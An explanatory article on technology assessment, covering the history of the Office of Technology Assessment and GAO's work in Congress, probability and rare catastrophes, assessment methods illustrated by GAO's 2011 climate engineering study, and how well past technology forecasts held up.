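# Technology assessment and the risks of future technologies

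## What is technology assessment?

Technology assessment is the systematic study of a technology's effects on society, including unintended and delayed ones, for people who must make decisions about it. An assessor, who may be a single researcher or a public office, asks how a technology such as fusion power or gene editing could affect health, work, the environment and the economy, and how a government might respond. The practice took its modern form in the United States Congress around 1970. Parliamentary offices, audit bodies and research institutes now do most of it.

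The best-known description of technology assessment comes from the *Technology Assessment Act of 1972*, in which Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The office's basic function was to give early indications of the "probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology, a phrase that does not clearly cover improbable impacts. Congress also wanted the office to trace cause and effect where it could, compare other ways of reaching the same goal, and identify where research was missing.

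Technology assessment still has no single authoritative definition, according to *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a Congressional Research Service history last updated in 2020. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit body of Congress, now carries out technology assessments itself and uses a broader definition than the Act. Its *Technology Assessment Design Handbook* (2021) describes a "thorough and balanced analysis" of an innovation's primary, secondary, indirect and delayed interactions with society, the environment and the economy, together with their present and foreseen consequences. The motor car shows why these distinctions matter. Faster travel was a primary effect, the commuter suburb an indirect one, and the warming of the climate by exhaust gases a delayed one.

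Technology assessment is easy to confuse with three related activities. Technology forecasting predicts what a technology will be able to do and when, but need not examine the consequences. Product safety testing checks whether a particular product harms its users under specified conditions. Health technology assessment compares the benefits and costs of drugs, devices and procedures, usually to help a health service or insurer decide whether to pay for them.

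### The Office of Technology Assessment

The demand for technology assessment came from legislators who felt outmatched by the executive branch, which in the 1960s kept bringing Congress large technical programmes that it had few experts of its own to help question. When Senator Edward Bartlett introduced a bill for a congressional science office in August 1963, he complained that committees had to rely on the very scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend its money. Representative Emilio Daddario's subcommittee began working on the problem that year and held hearings on a bill for an assessment office in 1970. Opponents thought a new bureaucracy would cost too much, and that GAO or the Congressional Research Service could do the job. Congress rejected these arguments when it created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, but accepted them when it closed the office in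 1995.

OTA's annual appropriation grew from $2 million in fiscal year 1974, its first, to $21.3 million by 1995. Congress capped OTA's staff at 143 for most of its last decade, and the office relied heavily on contractors. According to the Congressional Research Service, OTA produced about 750 publications, including background papers, case studies and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments.

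The Office of Technology Assessment's early years went badly. *Demand is the Hard Part* (Erica Goldman, Federation of American Scientists, 2026) recounts that by 1977 the founding director had resigned, the Republican vice chair of the board had quit, and a newspaper columnist was accusing Senator Edward Kennedy of taking over the office. Board members also had their own aides working inside the office. The board then stepped back from hiring and from choosing advisory panels. John Gibbons, who became director in 1979, prioritized staying out of party fights, and the office's reputation recovered.

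In 1995 a new Republican majority, intent on shrinking government, ended OTA's funding. Representative Ron Packard, who chaired the subcommittee responsible, said on the floor that OTA had done a good job but that other agencies did the same thing. Other critics complained that its work came too late, since a full study could take 18 months or more and sometimes appeared after the vote it was meant to inform. Many Republicans also suspected a liberal bias. Goldman gives a simpler explanation for the cut, which is that too few members ever used the office.

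Later events weaken Packard's argument and support Goldman's. If other agencies had been doing the same work, we would expect them to have continued it. But GAO began with only a pilot study in 2002, on biometric technologies for border control, and by April 2020 it had published 16 technology assessments, fewer than one a year. According to one analysis cited by the Congressional Research Service, Congress turned more often to the National Academies, the country's main scientific advisory bodies, but soon returned to its earlier level of use. So the work was not a duplicate, and most members do not seem to have missed it enough to replace it quickly. This may be partly because the 1972 Act let committee chairs and the board request studies, and let the director start one after consulting the board, but gave ordinary members no such right.

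By then the idea had spread to Europe. The French parliament set up an assessment office in 1983, the European Parliament in 1987, the British in 1989 and the German in 1990, and all four have outlasted the American original. European offices adapted the American model. The German parliament hands the work to a research institute in Karlsruhe, while the Danish Board of Technology became known for panels of lay citizens who question experts and then write the conclusions themselves. Some of OTA's critics thought it had never learned to draw on laypeople in this way.

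### Technology assessment in Congress since 2019

GAO took up the task seriously in January 2019, when it formed a team called Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics. *Science and Technology* (GAO, 2025) reported that the team had grown from 49 people to a projected 175 and had published 32 technology assessments in six years. In April 2026 GAO's acting head, Orice Williams Brown, gave a Senate subcommittee a list of 44 assessments, some still under way. The list, in *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (Brown, 2026), covers topics from irrigation and 5G networks to brain-computer interfaces, the origins of pandemics and generative AI.

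The team's position is less secure than its output suggests, because Congress never gave GAO a mandate in law to assess technologies. Congress instead gave directions in the reports that accompany spending bills, and it can drop them the same way. A draft bill from July 2026, the *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026*, would make the team a permanent part of GAO, but its drafters were still looking for a sponsor.

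GAO's budget is also in dispute, for reasons that have little to do with technology. The agency has accused the White House of breaking budget law, and in May 2026 a House committee approved a bill that would cut its funds by 25 percent. A Senate draft from November would instead raise them by nearly 6 percent, to $860 million, as Heller (2026) reported in *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts*. Stopgap funding runs out on 11 December 2026. The agency has had no permanent head since Gene Dodaro retired in 2025. Even with the Senate's increase, Brown expects it to have about 10 percent fewer staff than at the end of fiscal 2024.

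Some members of Congress want to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Legally, they need only funding, because Congress never repealed the 1972 Act. According to *Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)*, a fact sheet by the advocacy group CSRL, members have introduced bills to restore the funding in nearly every Congress since 2001. The closest recent attempt was in 2019, when the House voted $6 million for the office but the final budget left it out. Takano, Beyer and colleagues (2025) asked the House's appropriators for the same amount.

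At the end of October 2026, Representative Mark Takano and four colleagues, one of them a Republican, introduced a bill to create a successor, the Congressional Office of Technology. According to Will (2026), in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway*, the office would report on emerging trends, borrow scientists and engineers from universities and industry for up to a year, and answer members' questions within two weeks, plainly in reply to the old complaint about lateness. The bill does not specify a sum of money, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January.

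Supporters of the new office expect critics to argue again that it would duplicate the work of existing agencies. The Federation of American Scientists answers in *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act* that GAO mainly evaluates existing programmes, while the Congressional Research Service has to provide rapid information on every subject before Congress. This answer is weaker now than it was in 1995, because GAO has its own technology assessment team. The bill would require the new office to coordinate with both agencies.

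### Who asks, who writes, and why the result is a list of options

An assessment usually begins with a client, which at OTA was most often a committee of Congress. GAO takes requests from committees and members and does studies that Congress orders by law, but it often starts technology assessments on its own initiative, to be ready when several committees need the same thing. Its 2023 study of fusion energy was for four committees and eight individual members.

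Permanent staff write the assessments with a good deal of outside help. OTA put experts and interested parties who disagreed with one another on the same advisory panel. GAO has contracted with the National Academies to find specialists and convene meetings, and it asks outside experts to comment on the draft.

Technology assessments seldom contain recommendations. GAO makes recommendations in its ordinary audits, but in a technology assessment it may instead offer "policy options", which it explicitly says do not endorse a particular course of action. Its 2023 assessment of regenerative medicine, which aims to restore or replace damaged tissues and organs, offered eleven options, including giving smaller companies better access to federal regulatory experts.

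OTA had a political reason for this restraint. Six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, governed the office, and if it had kept issuing verdicts, it would soon have lost the support of half of them. Jon Peha, a Carnegie Mellon University professor quoted by the Congressional Research Service, said in 2006 that many members of Congress want a trustworthy account of their choices, with the pros and cons of each, and do not want to be told what to do.

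The other reason is that technical expertise cannot settle value judgements. Suppose an assessor finds that a dam would supply a million homes with power and flood a valley where four thousand people live. Hydrology can support both findings, but it cannot determine whether the power justifies flooding the valley. In a democracy, that judgement is left to people whom voters can remove from office.

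Offering options does not make a study neutral, however. Richard Sclove, in a report for the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, objected that OTA sometimes gave a misleading impression of objectivity, because choosing which effects to study, and by what criteria, involves value judgments. A purely technical finding can also come very close to a verdict on a policy. A 1984 OTA paper cast doubt on President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. The Pentagon asked the office to withdraw it, and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused OTA staff of trying to discredit the plan. Gibbons sent the paper to three reviewers, who advised him to stand by it, and the office refused to withdraw it. The paper made no recommendation, but readers who accepted that the shield would not work had little reason to consider ways of building it.

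### Risk, probability and catastrophe

Any study of the future deals with events that may or may not happen, and a few concepts from probability theory help to distinguish them. A risk is a possible harm. Assessors describe it by how likely it is and how bad it would be, and analysts often multiply the two. The product is useful for comparing risks, but it is the same for a certain loss of a thousand lives and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a million.

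A probability distribution lists every possible outcome with its probability, and the probabilities add up to 100 percent. Here is an invented distribution for the number of deaths an imaginary industrial process might cause over its whole period of use.

| Deaths | Probability | Probability of this many or fewer | Deaths × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| 10 | 40% | 70% | 4 |
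| 100 | 25% | 95% | 25 |
| 1,000 | 4.9% | 99.9% | 49 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 100% | 1,000 |

The median is the outcome with half the probability on either side of it. The running total of the third column passes 50 percent in the second row, so the median is 10 deaths. The expected value is the average of all the outcomes, each weighted by its probability. It is the sum of the last column, 1,078 deaths. In 999 cases out of 1,000, the process kills fewer people than that. Nearly all of the expected value comes from the bottom row, which has a probability of 0.1 percent. If the assessor moved that probability to the row with no deaths, the expected value would fall to 78 and the median would stay at 10.

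The bottom row is this distribution's tail, which holds the extreme and unlikely outcomes. Where a tail begins is a convention, so another analyst might include the row above. For a familiar hazard such as car crashes, assessors can estimate probabilities by counting past cases. A technology that nobody has used yet has no past cases, so a probability has to express how confident the assessor is, given the available evidence.

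A rare catastrophe is an outcome that assessors judge unlikely but that would do very great harm, on the scale of a society or the world. A million deaths would be enough to qualify, but a terrible industrial accident that killed a thousand people would not, because most societies could absorb it. Existential risk is narrower and covers only human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The Second World War killed more than fifty million people but was not an existential catastrophe, because humanity recovered. A worldwide tyranny that no later generation could overthrow would be one, even if it came to power without killing anybody.

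## How is a technology assessed before it is in use?

Assessing a technology before it is in use usually takes six steps. The assessor sets the scope, describes the technology and its maturity, projects how it will develop, traces its effects, evaluates them, and sets out what a government could do. The order has changed little since 1971, when the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research contractor, wrote a seven-step procedure for the White House science office and tried it on subjects including industrial enzymes, sea farming and computer networks. MITRE's assessors also had to state their assumptions about the society that would receive the technology. Near the end, they listed possible government actions and reassessed the technology's effects in light of them, since a tax or a safety rule might change those effects.

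Joseph Coates, who worked on technology assessment at the National Science Foundation and then at OTA, listed ten tasks for an assessor a few years later. Some are easy to forget, such as finding out who will make the decision, who stands to gain or lose by it, what other ways there are to reach the same goal, and which outside events could upset the analysis.

GAO's 2021 handbook divides an assessment into three stages. ExecutiveGov, a news site on federal contracting, lists them as determining the scope, developing an initial design and implementing it. Much of the handbook is about running a study well. GAO tells its teams to consider their resources, their independence and what Congress needs, and to expect to revise the design as they learn more. It suggests expert panels, interviews, site visits and literature reviews, among other methods, and leaves the choice to the team.

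GAO's *Climate engineering* (2011) illustrates the steps well. It assesses proposals to cool the planet deliberately. Nobody had tried any of them on a scale that could affect the climate.

### Setting the scope and rating maturity

Representative Eddie Bernice Johnson, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, asked for the study, which ran from January 2010 to July 2011. GAO divided the technologies into two groups. Carbon dioxide removal takes the gas out of the air, for example with chemical filters or by adding iron to the ocean so that more algae grow. Solar radiation management reflects more sunlight back into space, for example by spraying sulphate particles into the stratosphere, as large volcanic eruptions do. The team chose six removal and seven reflection technologies. It dropped a few others, such as making the ocean surface more reflective, because researchers had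 published too little about them.

Setting the scope also means deciding what to leave out. GAO did not examine whether the climate was changing, or whether any change would justify using these technologies. It did not study several technologies in use together, and it declined to compare a world with climate engineering to one without it. These limits kept the study manageable, but a government deciding whether to spray the stratosphere would need that comparison, because a weaker monsoon is a reason not to spray only if the monsoon would be stronger without spraying.

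GAO rated maturity using technology readiness levels, a nine-point scale that NASA and the US Defense Department also use. At level 1, researchers have reported the basic principles, and at level 3, experiments support the critical parts of the idea. At level 6, engineers have demonstrated a prototype in a realistic setting, and at level 9, the finished system has worked in actual operation. A technology must meet the requirements of every lower level first. GAO called any technology below level 6 immature, and none that it examined scored above 3. The table gives some of GAO's findings, with effects on atmospheric carbon dioxide in parts per million (ppm).

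| Technology | Readiness | Possible effect | Published cost estimates | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capturing CO2 from air | 3 | No obvious limit | $27 to $630 or more per ton, before transport and storage | Leaks from underground stores |
| Burning plants for energy and storing the CO2 | 2 | 50–150 ppm less by 2100 | $150–$500 per ton, before transport and storage | Competition for land, dearer food |
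| Fertilizing the ocean | 2 | 10–30 ppm less by 2100 | $8–$80 per ton | Zones of ocean without oxygen |
| Particles in the stratosphere | 1 | Could offset a doubling of CO2 | $35–$65 billion in the first year, then $13–$25 billion a year | Weaker monsoons, ozone loss |
| Brightening sea clouds | 2 | Could offset a doubling of CO2 | $2.4–$4.8 billion, before operating costs | Large regional changes in rainfall |
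| Reflectors in space | 2 | Could offset a doubling of CO2 | $1.3 trillion to just under $5 trillion | Uneven cooling between regions |

The cost figures are weak because GAO took them from the literature and could not establish how reliable they were. For stratospheric particles, it scaled up a published estimate for a smaller quantity of gas, assuming that a larger operation would be no cheaper per ton.

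The readiness ratings are also a poor guide to how soon somebody could act, because a low rating may reflect a missing plan more than difficult engineering. Anyone can paint a roof white, but GAO rated white roofs at level 1 because nobody had a concrete plan for painting enough of them to affect the world's climate. The team acknowledged this as a key limitation. Stratospheric particles also got a 1, below mirrors in space, because the team found no design for a complete system in the literature. The experts GAO consulted disagreed widely about how soon somebody could act. Some thought that a "rogue" actor could spray the stratosphere alone, while others imagined "the largest engineering project in the history of people".

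GAO (2020) presents readiness ratings as a way to manage the development of a technology and decide whether it is ready. A programme manager can use them to judge whether a system is likely to work, but not whether it would be safe to use.

### Projecting how the technology will develop

The simplest way to project a development is trend extrapolation. An analyst plots past measurements, fits a line or curve to them, and extends it. For instance, the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air rose from 317 ppm in 1960 to 390 in 2010, according to the series in GAO's study. At that average rate, about 1.5 ppm a year, a straight line reaches about 520 in 2100. But the rise sped up over the period, and at the rate of its last ten years, 2.1 ppm a year, the line reaches about 580. The analyst cannot choose between these periods from the measurements alone, and needs a reason to think that whatever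 drove the trend will continue.

A technology that is not yet in use has no usage data to extrapolate from, so assessors look for trends in the things it depends on. For example, climate engineering depends on good climate models, which need fast computers. Officials at the US weather and ocean agency told GAO that, if computing power kept growing at its historical rate, machines able to model the whole Earth in cells a few kilometres wide should exist by 2025. To forecast the spread of a new product, analysts often use an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, and then levels off. However, early sales figures fit curves that level off at very different heights.

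Where there is no trend to extend, assessors can ask experts. In an ordinary committee, the most senior or most talkative member may sway the rest. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked for the US Air Force, devised the Delphi survey in the 1950s to prevent this. Experts answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously. The organizer then sends everyone a summary, typically the median and the range that holds the middle half of the answers, and asks people outside that range for their reasons. Everyone reads these reasons before answering again, and the process repeats until the answers no longer change. The result is a median date or probability, a measure of the remaining disagreement, and the experts' arguments.

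In an early RAND trial, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. The highest estimate was a hundred times the lowest in the first round, and only about twice the lowest in the last. People may move towards the median simply because it is the median, so this convergence is not in itself evidence of accuracy.

GAO also consulted experts in three rounds. Six people wrote scenarios, 28 others commented on them, and 11 more discussed a summary of the comments. This was not a Delphi survey, because nobody gave a numerical estimate and then revised it after considering other people's reasons. The team could therefore describe the range of opinion among its 45 experts, but could not tell whether exchanging reasons would have narrowed it.

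### Cross-impact analysis

A basic Delphi survey treats each event separately, although one event may make another more likely. Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer devised cross-impact analysis in the 1960s to account for such effects. The analyst lists possible events and obtains a probability for each. Then, for every pair, the analyst asks how much one event would change the probability of the other.

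Here is an invented example. Event A is that the major economies agree on a high price for carbon emissions by 2040. Event B is that companies are by then removing carbon dioxide from the air on a large scale. Experts give A a probability of 0.3 and B a probability of 0.4, and they think that a carbon price would raise the probability of B to 0.7. The probability that both occur is the probability of A times the probability of B given A:

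0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21

If the events were independent, it would be only 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12.

The experts' figures also determine the probability of B without a carbon price. The total probability of B is 0.4, of which 0.21 comes from cases where A also occurs. The remaining 0.19 comes from cases where A does not occur, which have a total probability of 0.7. So if A does not occur, the probability of B is 0.19 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.27.

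| Outcome | With the experts' figures | If A and B were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| A only | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| B only | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Neither | 0.51 | 0.42 |

The arithmetic helps to catch mistakes. Some experts may have meant 0.4 as the chance of B without a carbon price, in which case the overall probability of B would be 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.49, and they would have to correct one of their answers. Other sets of answers are impossible. If A had a probability of 0.6 and the other figures stayed the same, the probability of A and B together would be 0.42, which is more than the 0.4 for B alone.

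With ten events, there are 90 such influences to ask about and 1,024 possible combinations of outcomes, so analysts use a computer. In a common version, the program picks an event at random, uses its probability to randomly decide whether it occurs, adjusts the probabilities of the others, and repeats this until it has settled every event. After thousands of runs, the analyst counts how often each event and each combination occurred. This produces revised probabilities and can show which event most influences the rest. But the results depend on the experts' guesses, and most people find it harder to judge how one event would affect another than to judge either by itself.

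### Scenarios

Experts who will not put probabilities on the distant future may still be able to write scenarios, which describe several ways it could turn out. A group usually picks a date, lists the forces that could shape events until then, and chooses the two or three that seem both important and uncertain. It then combines different levels of these forces and writes a story for each combination that seems worth exploring.

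GAO brought its six scenario writers together for a day in July 2010, after they had answered a questionnaire. They chose two factors, the size of a federal research programme on climate engineering and the strictness of limits on carbon emissions. Three levels of each gave nine combinations, of which the group developed four. For each of the four, they judged how great the risks would be from 2030 onwards in three situations: a sudden climate emergency, in which leaders might use an untested technology; continued warming; and no further warming, in which case the research money might have been wasted.

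| Scenario | Research programme | Carbon limits | Risk in an emergency | Risk from continued warming | Risk of wasted money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | Little or none | Very high | High | Near zero |
| II | Medium | Medium | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Moderate |
| III | Large | Little or none | Moderate | High | Moderate |
| IV | Large | Strict | Low to moderate | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |

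These levels are rough judgements that may combine probability and severity, and GAO warned that they are not necessarily comparable across kinds of risk. A reader can still compare the scenarios within a column. A large research programme without carbon limits (III) makes an emergency less dangerous than in scenario I, but leaves the risk from continued warming high. In that scenario, researchers invent cheaper ways to take carbon dioxide out of the air, but industry has no reason to buy them.

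One expert pointed out that the two factors also affect each other. Limits on carbon would encourage people to invest in removal research, because they could expect the results to be used. The scenarios left out this link, which a cross-impact analysis could have included.

The German sociologist Ortwin Renn gave a more general warning about scenarios in a 1982 review of assessment methods, republished in English in *Back to the Roots* (Grunwald, Krings and colleagues, 2025). He was writing mainly about scenarios that analysts run on models of the economy, and found them useful for studying how a new technology might affect other parts of society. But analysts choose the assumptions, so they can build a model that gives the result they want and present it as science. They are also unlikely to capture consumers' behaviour, political reactions, or fast-changing systems.

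Reviewers of the climate study also questioned the rationale for its scenarios. GAO replied that it had used them mainly to prompt discussion among other experts, and that it was confident different scenarios would have led to similar results. GAO could have tested this by sending different scenarios to different experts. It did something very similar in its survey of the public, where half the respondents read about one pair of technologies and half about another.

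### Tracing first-order and later effects

Assessors then work out what would happen if people used the technology. The first-order effect of particles in the stratosphere is to scatter sunlight, so less of it reaches the ground and the Earth cools. Later effects often come through other natural systems or people's reactions. Assessors find them by running computer models, studying similar past events, and asking people who know the affected industries and regions.

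The obvious comparison for stratospheric particles is a volcanic eruption. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, total sunlight fell by less than 3 percent, but the peak output of some solar power stations in California fell by up to 20 percent. GAO explained that these stations concentrate direct sunlight and cannot use scattered light. An assessment based only on total sunlight would have missed most of this effect.

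Models suggested larger consequences. In one modelling study that GAO reviewed, average global rainfall hardly changed, but the summer monsoon brought much less rain to India and northern China, which could threaten food and water supplies. In another, the Antarctic ozone hole took about 30 years longer to recover. The particles last only about a year, so somebody would have to keep replacing them. If the spraying stopped abruptly, temperatures would rise quickly, and people would struggle to adapt.

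The next steps in the chain are political, and the evidence for them is much thinner. A country might start spraying on its own, and its neighbours might blame it for a drought whether or not the spraying caused it. One opponent of research described wars over clouds and rainfall, and hundreds of millions of deaths from crop failures and chaotic weather. GAO printed this as one expert's view and gave it no probability. It also asked its experts for unlikely events with very large effects and listed their answers, which included a test of the technology that happened to coincide with a volcanic eruption and cooled the Earth far too much.

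A long chain of effects can be unlikely even when each step is likely. If an assessor is 80 percent sure of each of four steps, assuming the earlier ones have happened, the probability of the whole chain is only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 percent. The assessor may also have missed other chains.

Some analysts trace effects more formally, with a method that Renn calls interdependency analysis. They model the economy and the environment as separate systems and feed the output of one into the next, so that a change in production can affect pollution, and the cost of dealing with pollution can affect demand. American agencies used a model of this kind, the Strategic Environmental Assessment System, for legally required environmental studies. Renn objects that the analyst has to treat everything outside the model as constant. The links inside it are also hard to measure, so analysts often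 have to use rough estimates.

### Evaluating the effects

Once the assessor has a list of effects, somebody has to judge how good or bad they are. Renn examined more than a dozen ways to do this and had objections to all of them. Renn argued that facts and values can be separated in theory but are mixed at every stage in practice.

One approach is to set a threshold for expected damage. Engineers estimate how much of a pollutant a plant will emit, how it will spread, and how many people it will harm. A regulator then compares the result with a limit, which may be based on what the best available equipment can achieve or on the harm from a familiar hazard. For example, if the limit is the harm from natural radiation, which causes an average of 0.05 deaths a year among the plant's neighbours, a plant that causes 0.02 passes. Thresholds are easy to understand and enforce, and Renn accepts that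 institutions need them. But this plant would pass even if it made nothing useful, or if a cheap filter would halve the deaths. The comparison also leaves out how the plant might interact with other sources of harm. Nature is not a sensible standard either, since many technologies exist to protect people from it. Finally, a figure for expected damage can hide a small chance of a disaster.

Other methods judge a technology's risks by what the public will accept. Chauncey Starr, an American engineer, compared risks that people had accepted in the past, and concluded in 1969 that they tolerate about a thousand times more risk in activities they choose than in those that others impose on them. A regulator could hold a new technology to the same standard. Renn objected that this assumes people knew the dangers at the time and made a rational choice. The alternative is to ask people now what risks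 they would accept, but this works only if they understand the risk and have settled views about it.

Public opinion about a future technology is hard to measure when few people know what it is. The U.S. Government Accountability Office (GAO) surveyed 1,006 American adults about climate engineering in the summer of 2010, and about 65 percent had never heard of it. GAO therefore gave each respondent a short description first. Half read about white roofs and capturing carbon dioxide from the air, which experts considered fairly safe, and half read about stratospheric particles and ocean fertilization, which experts considered less safe. About 50 percent of the first group and 75 percent of the second were at least somewhat concerned about harm, but about 65 percent of each group supported research. GAO acknowledged that its descriptions probably influenced the answers. The overall response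 rate was only 7 percent, although GAO weighted the results and judged the sample representative.

Cost-benefit analysis measures every effect of a technology in money. The analyst lists the effects, estimates the size of each, multiplies uncertain ones by their probabilities, and puts a price on each. The analyst then discounts later sums, which means counting them for less than earlier ones. At a discount rate of 3 percent, $103 next year is worth $100 today. Finally, the analyst subtracts the costs from the benefits.

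The discount rate can greatly change the estimated cost. Spraying the stratosphere for fifty years, at the lower cost figures in the 2011 study, would cost $672 billion. Discounting reduces this to about $370 billion at a rate of 3 percent and about $210 billion at 7 percent. GAO made no such calculation. The analyst would also need to put a price on the benefits of cooling, such as preventing floods and heatwaves, and on the harm to monsoons and the ozone layer.

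Economists usually approve a project if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off. If spraying saved some countries $900 billion and cost Indian farmers $300 billion, it would pass this test even if the farmers were paid nothing. Renn criticizes cost-benefit analysis for leaving out who gains and who loses, and adds that no payment can compensate someone for their own death. Some effects cannot be measured on a common scale, or cannot be given a number at all.

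Analysts often price the effects they can and describe the rest in words. Renn thinks this is reasonable but risky, because a developer can often reduce the priced costs by increasing the unpriced harm. For example, if the analysis left out ozone damage, a cheap particle that destroyed ozone would look better than an expensive one that didn't.

Multi-attribute analysis compares options without converting their effects into money. Decision-makers say how much weight they give each kind of effect and how willing they are to take risks, and analysts use their answers to score the options. Renn liked the continuing dialogue between the two groups, but saw that the method needs decision-makers who agree with one another and do not contradict themselves. The choice of formula can also decide the result. Suppose one option scores 8 out of 10 for cooling and 2 for its effect on rainfall, while another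 scores 5 on both. The options tie at 10 if the analyst adds the scores, but the second wins by 25 to 16 if the analyst multiplies them.

The table sets out Renn's main objections to the other methods.

| Method | How it works | Renn's main objections |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare measures | Judge a project by its effect on income per head or a similar figure | They omit the environment and social security, and analysts can pick the figure that suits them |
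| Marginal cost analysis | Spend on safety until the last mark spent buys exactly one mark's worth of safety | It cannot show whether the technology is acceptable at all, or which alternative is best |
| Risk-benefit analysis | Compare risks, instead of costs, with benefits | It still needs a common measure, such as a price for a human life |
| Social indicators | Score a project on several measures of the quality of life | The choice of indicators and their weights is hard to justify |
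| Voting | Let those affected decide | A project can pass with small gains for many people and severe losses for a few |
| Citizens' panels | Inform a group of citizens and let them deliberate | The panel still needs criteria, and others may not accept its authority |
| Bargaining between interest groups | Accept whatever compromise emerges | Small groups with a lot to gain organize best, and harms with little publicity go unnoticed |
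| Budget planning systems | Set goals, compare programmes and check the results | Planners can pass off their own values as economic rationality |

Renn concluded that no single procedure is correct and recommended a combination. The assessor would start from a human need, such as heating or light, and compare ways of meeting it. The assessor would use social indicators and interdependency analysis to help trace the consequences, and a participation process to judge them. Marginal cost analysis would come only at the end, to decide how much to spend on safety.

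This would have changed the climate study considerably. The need there is a climate people can live with, and the obvious ways to meet it include cutting emissions, adapting to warming and climate engineering. GAO described these alternatives and asked the public about some of them, but it did not compare their effects. Coates's list, which includes looking for other ways to reach the same goal, would have supported the same change.

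### Framing policy options

The last step is to turn the findings into policy options. Under the 2021 handbook, GAO's teams identify a policy objective, gather evidence, list possible options and the dimensions for comparing them, analyse the options, and present the results.

The climate study predates the handbook and has no formal list of options. GAO concluded that none of the technologies was a viable response to climate change at the time, and that significant improvements would probably take decades of research. It repeated its 2010 recommendation that the White House coordinate federal work on the subject. In fiscal years 2009 and 2010, agencies had spent only $1.9 million on research into specific climate engineering approaches.

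Most of the 45 experts wanted to start significant research immediately or very soon. Some were convinced that the world would need the technology, and others wanted insurance against the worst climate scenarios. Supporters generally favoured a federal programme with international partners, public involvement and a continuing search for new risks. A few experts opposed research because they feared it would lead to dangerous uses or give politicians an excuse not to cut emissions. One of them wanted a legally binding ban on the riskiest techniques.

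If GAO had followed its later procedure, it might have set an objective such as being ready for a climate emergency without making a reckless response more likely. The options could then have included leaving research to universities, paying for models and laboratory work but not outdoor tests, setting up an international programme, and negotiating a ban. The four scenarios cover part of this range, because governments can choose both of the factors they are built on. But none of them includes a ban, so readers cannot use the study to compare the opponents' proposal with the others.

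The two sides disagreed mainly about what people would do with the results of research. Supporters thought research would expose the riskiest technologies, and that leaders who understood the side effects would be less likely to act rashly in a crisis. Opponents thought leaders would be tempted to use a technology once it was developed. The survey provides a little evidence on whether climate engineering would weaken support for cutting emissions. About three-quarters of the public supported more efficient cars and power plants, and about half supported developing climate engineering, so evidently many people supported both. But GAO acknowledged that it could not say with any confidence whether support for cutting emissions would fall as people learned more about climate engineering, because so few had heard of it.

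## How well do assessments foresee what happens?

GAO's climate engineering study correctly forecast the computers that climate modellers would have by 2025. By 2023, American researchers were using a supercomputer in Tennessee to model the whole Earth in cells a few kilometres wide. GAO also wanted to know whether learning about climate engineering makes people less willing to cut emissions, which is much harder to determine.

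Forecasters have been better at predicting when a technology will arrive than what it will do to society. Researchers have also studied the record of arrival forecasts far more closely.

### Forecasts about the telephone

Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reviewed predictions made about the telephone between its invention in 1876 and the Second World War to see which were good, which were wrong, and why.

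Some forecasts of the telephone's development were very good. In 1878, when most telephones joined just two places, Alexander Graham Bell wrote to the organizers of a new telephone company and described a network in which wires ran from homes, shops and factories to a central office that could connect any two of them. Other people expected the telephone to do what radio later did. A Hungarian service sent news to subscribers by telephone, and according to American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight*, a phonograph attached to the receiver could record it for them to play later.

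Forecasts of social effects were often less successful. Journalists and reformers predicted that the telephone would defeat crime, but criminals could use it too. Neither its developers nor law enforcement experts had made that forecast. The telephone also had some opposing effects. It made skyscrapers full of offices practical, because messengers no longer had to carry every note up and down, but it also helped businesses and families move to the suburbs. Someone who foresaw one of these effects could easily have thought it ruled out the other.

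Pool thought the best forecasters combined technical knowledge with market analysis. But Bell and his partners were also building the network, so they could help make their own forecasts come true, which an outside assessor cannot do. The telephone is also only one case, and a very successful one.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed 100 innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each forecast on a five-point scale, from remarkable and correct to badly misguided. About 45 percent had an average rating good enough to count as accurate. The best-rated forecasts included the widespread use of computers in business and satellite broadcasts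 to homes. Human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the worst-rated.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, concluded that they probably did not mean something weaker. They rated the less likely innovations on a second list as "even money bets, give or take a factor of five", which means odds between one to five and five to one, or probabilities between about 17 and 83 percent. Everything on the main list should therefore have been more than 83 percent likely. On this reading, they expected at least 83 of the 100 innovations, and about 45 occurred.

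About 80 percent of the 1967 forecasts about computers and communications were correct, compared with 50 percent or less in every other field. Forecasters had no similar trend to extend for hibernation, but Albright suggested that they did for computers, which people could already see improving and getting cheaper.

It is still hard to say whether 45 percent is a good score. As Muehlhauser points out, nobody in 1967 asked other well-informed people to judge the same 100 innovations, so there is nothing to compare it with. Some items, such as new techniques for keeping fit, were also so vague that the experts disagreed about whether they had happened.

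### Larger samples

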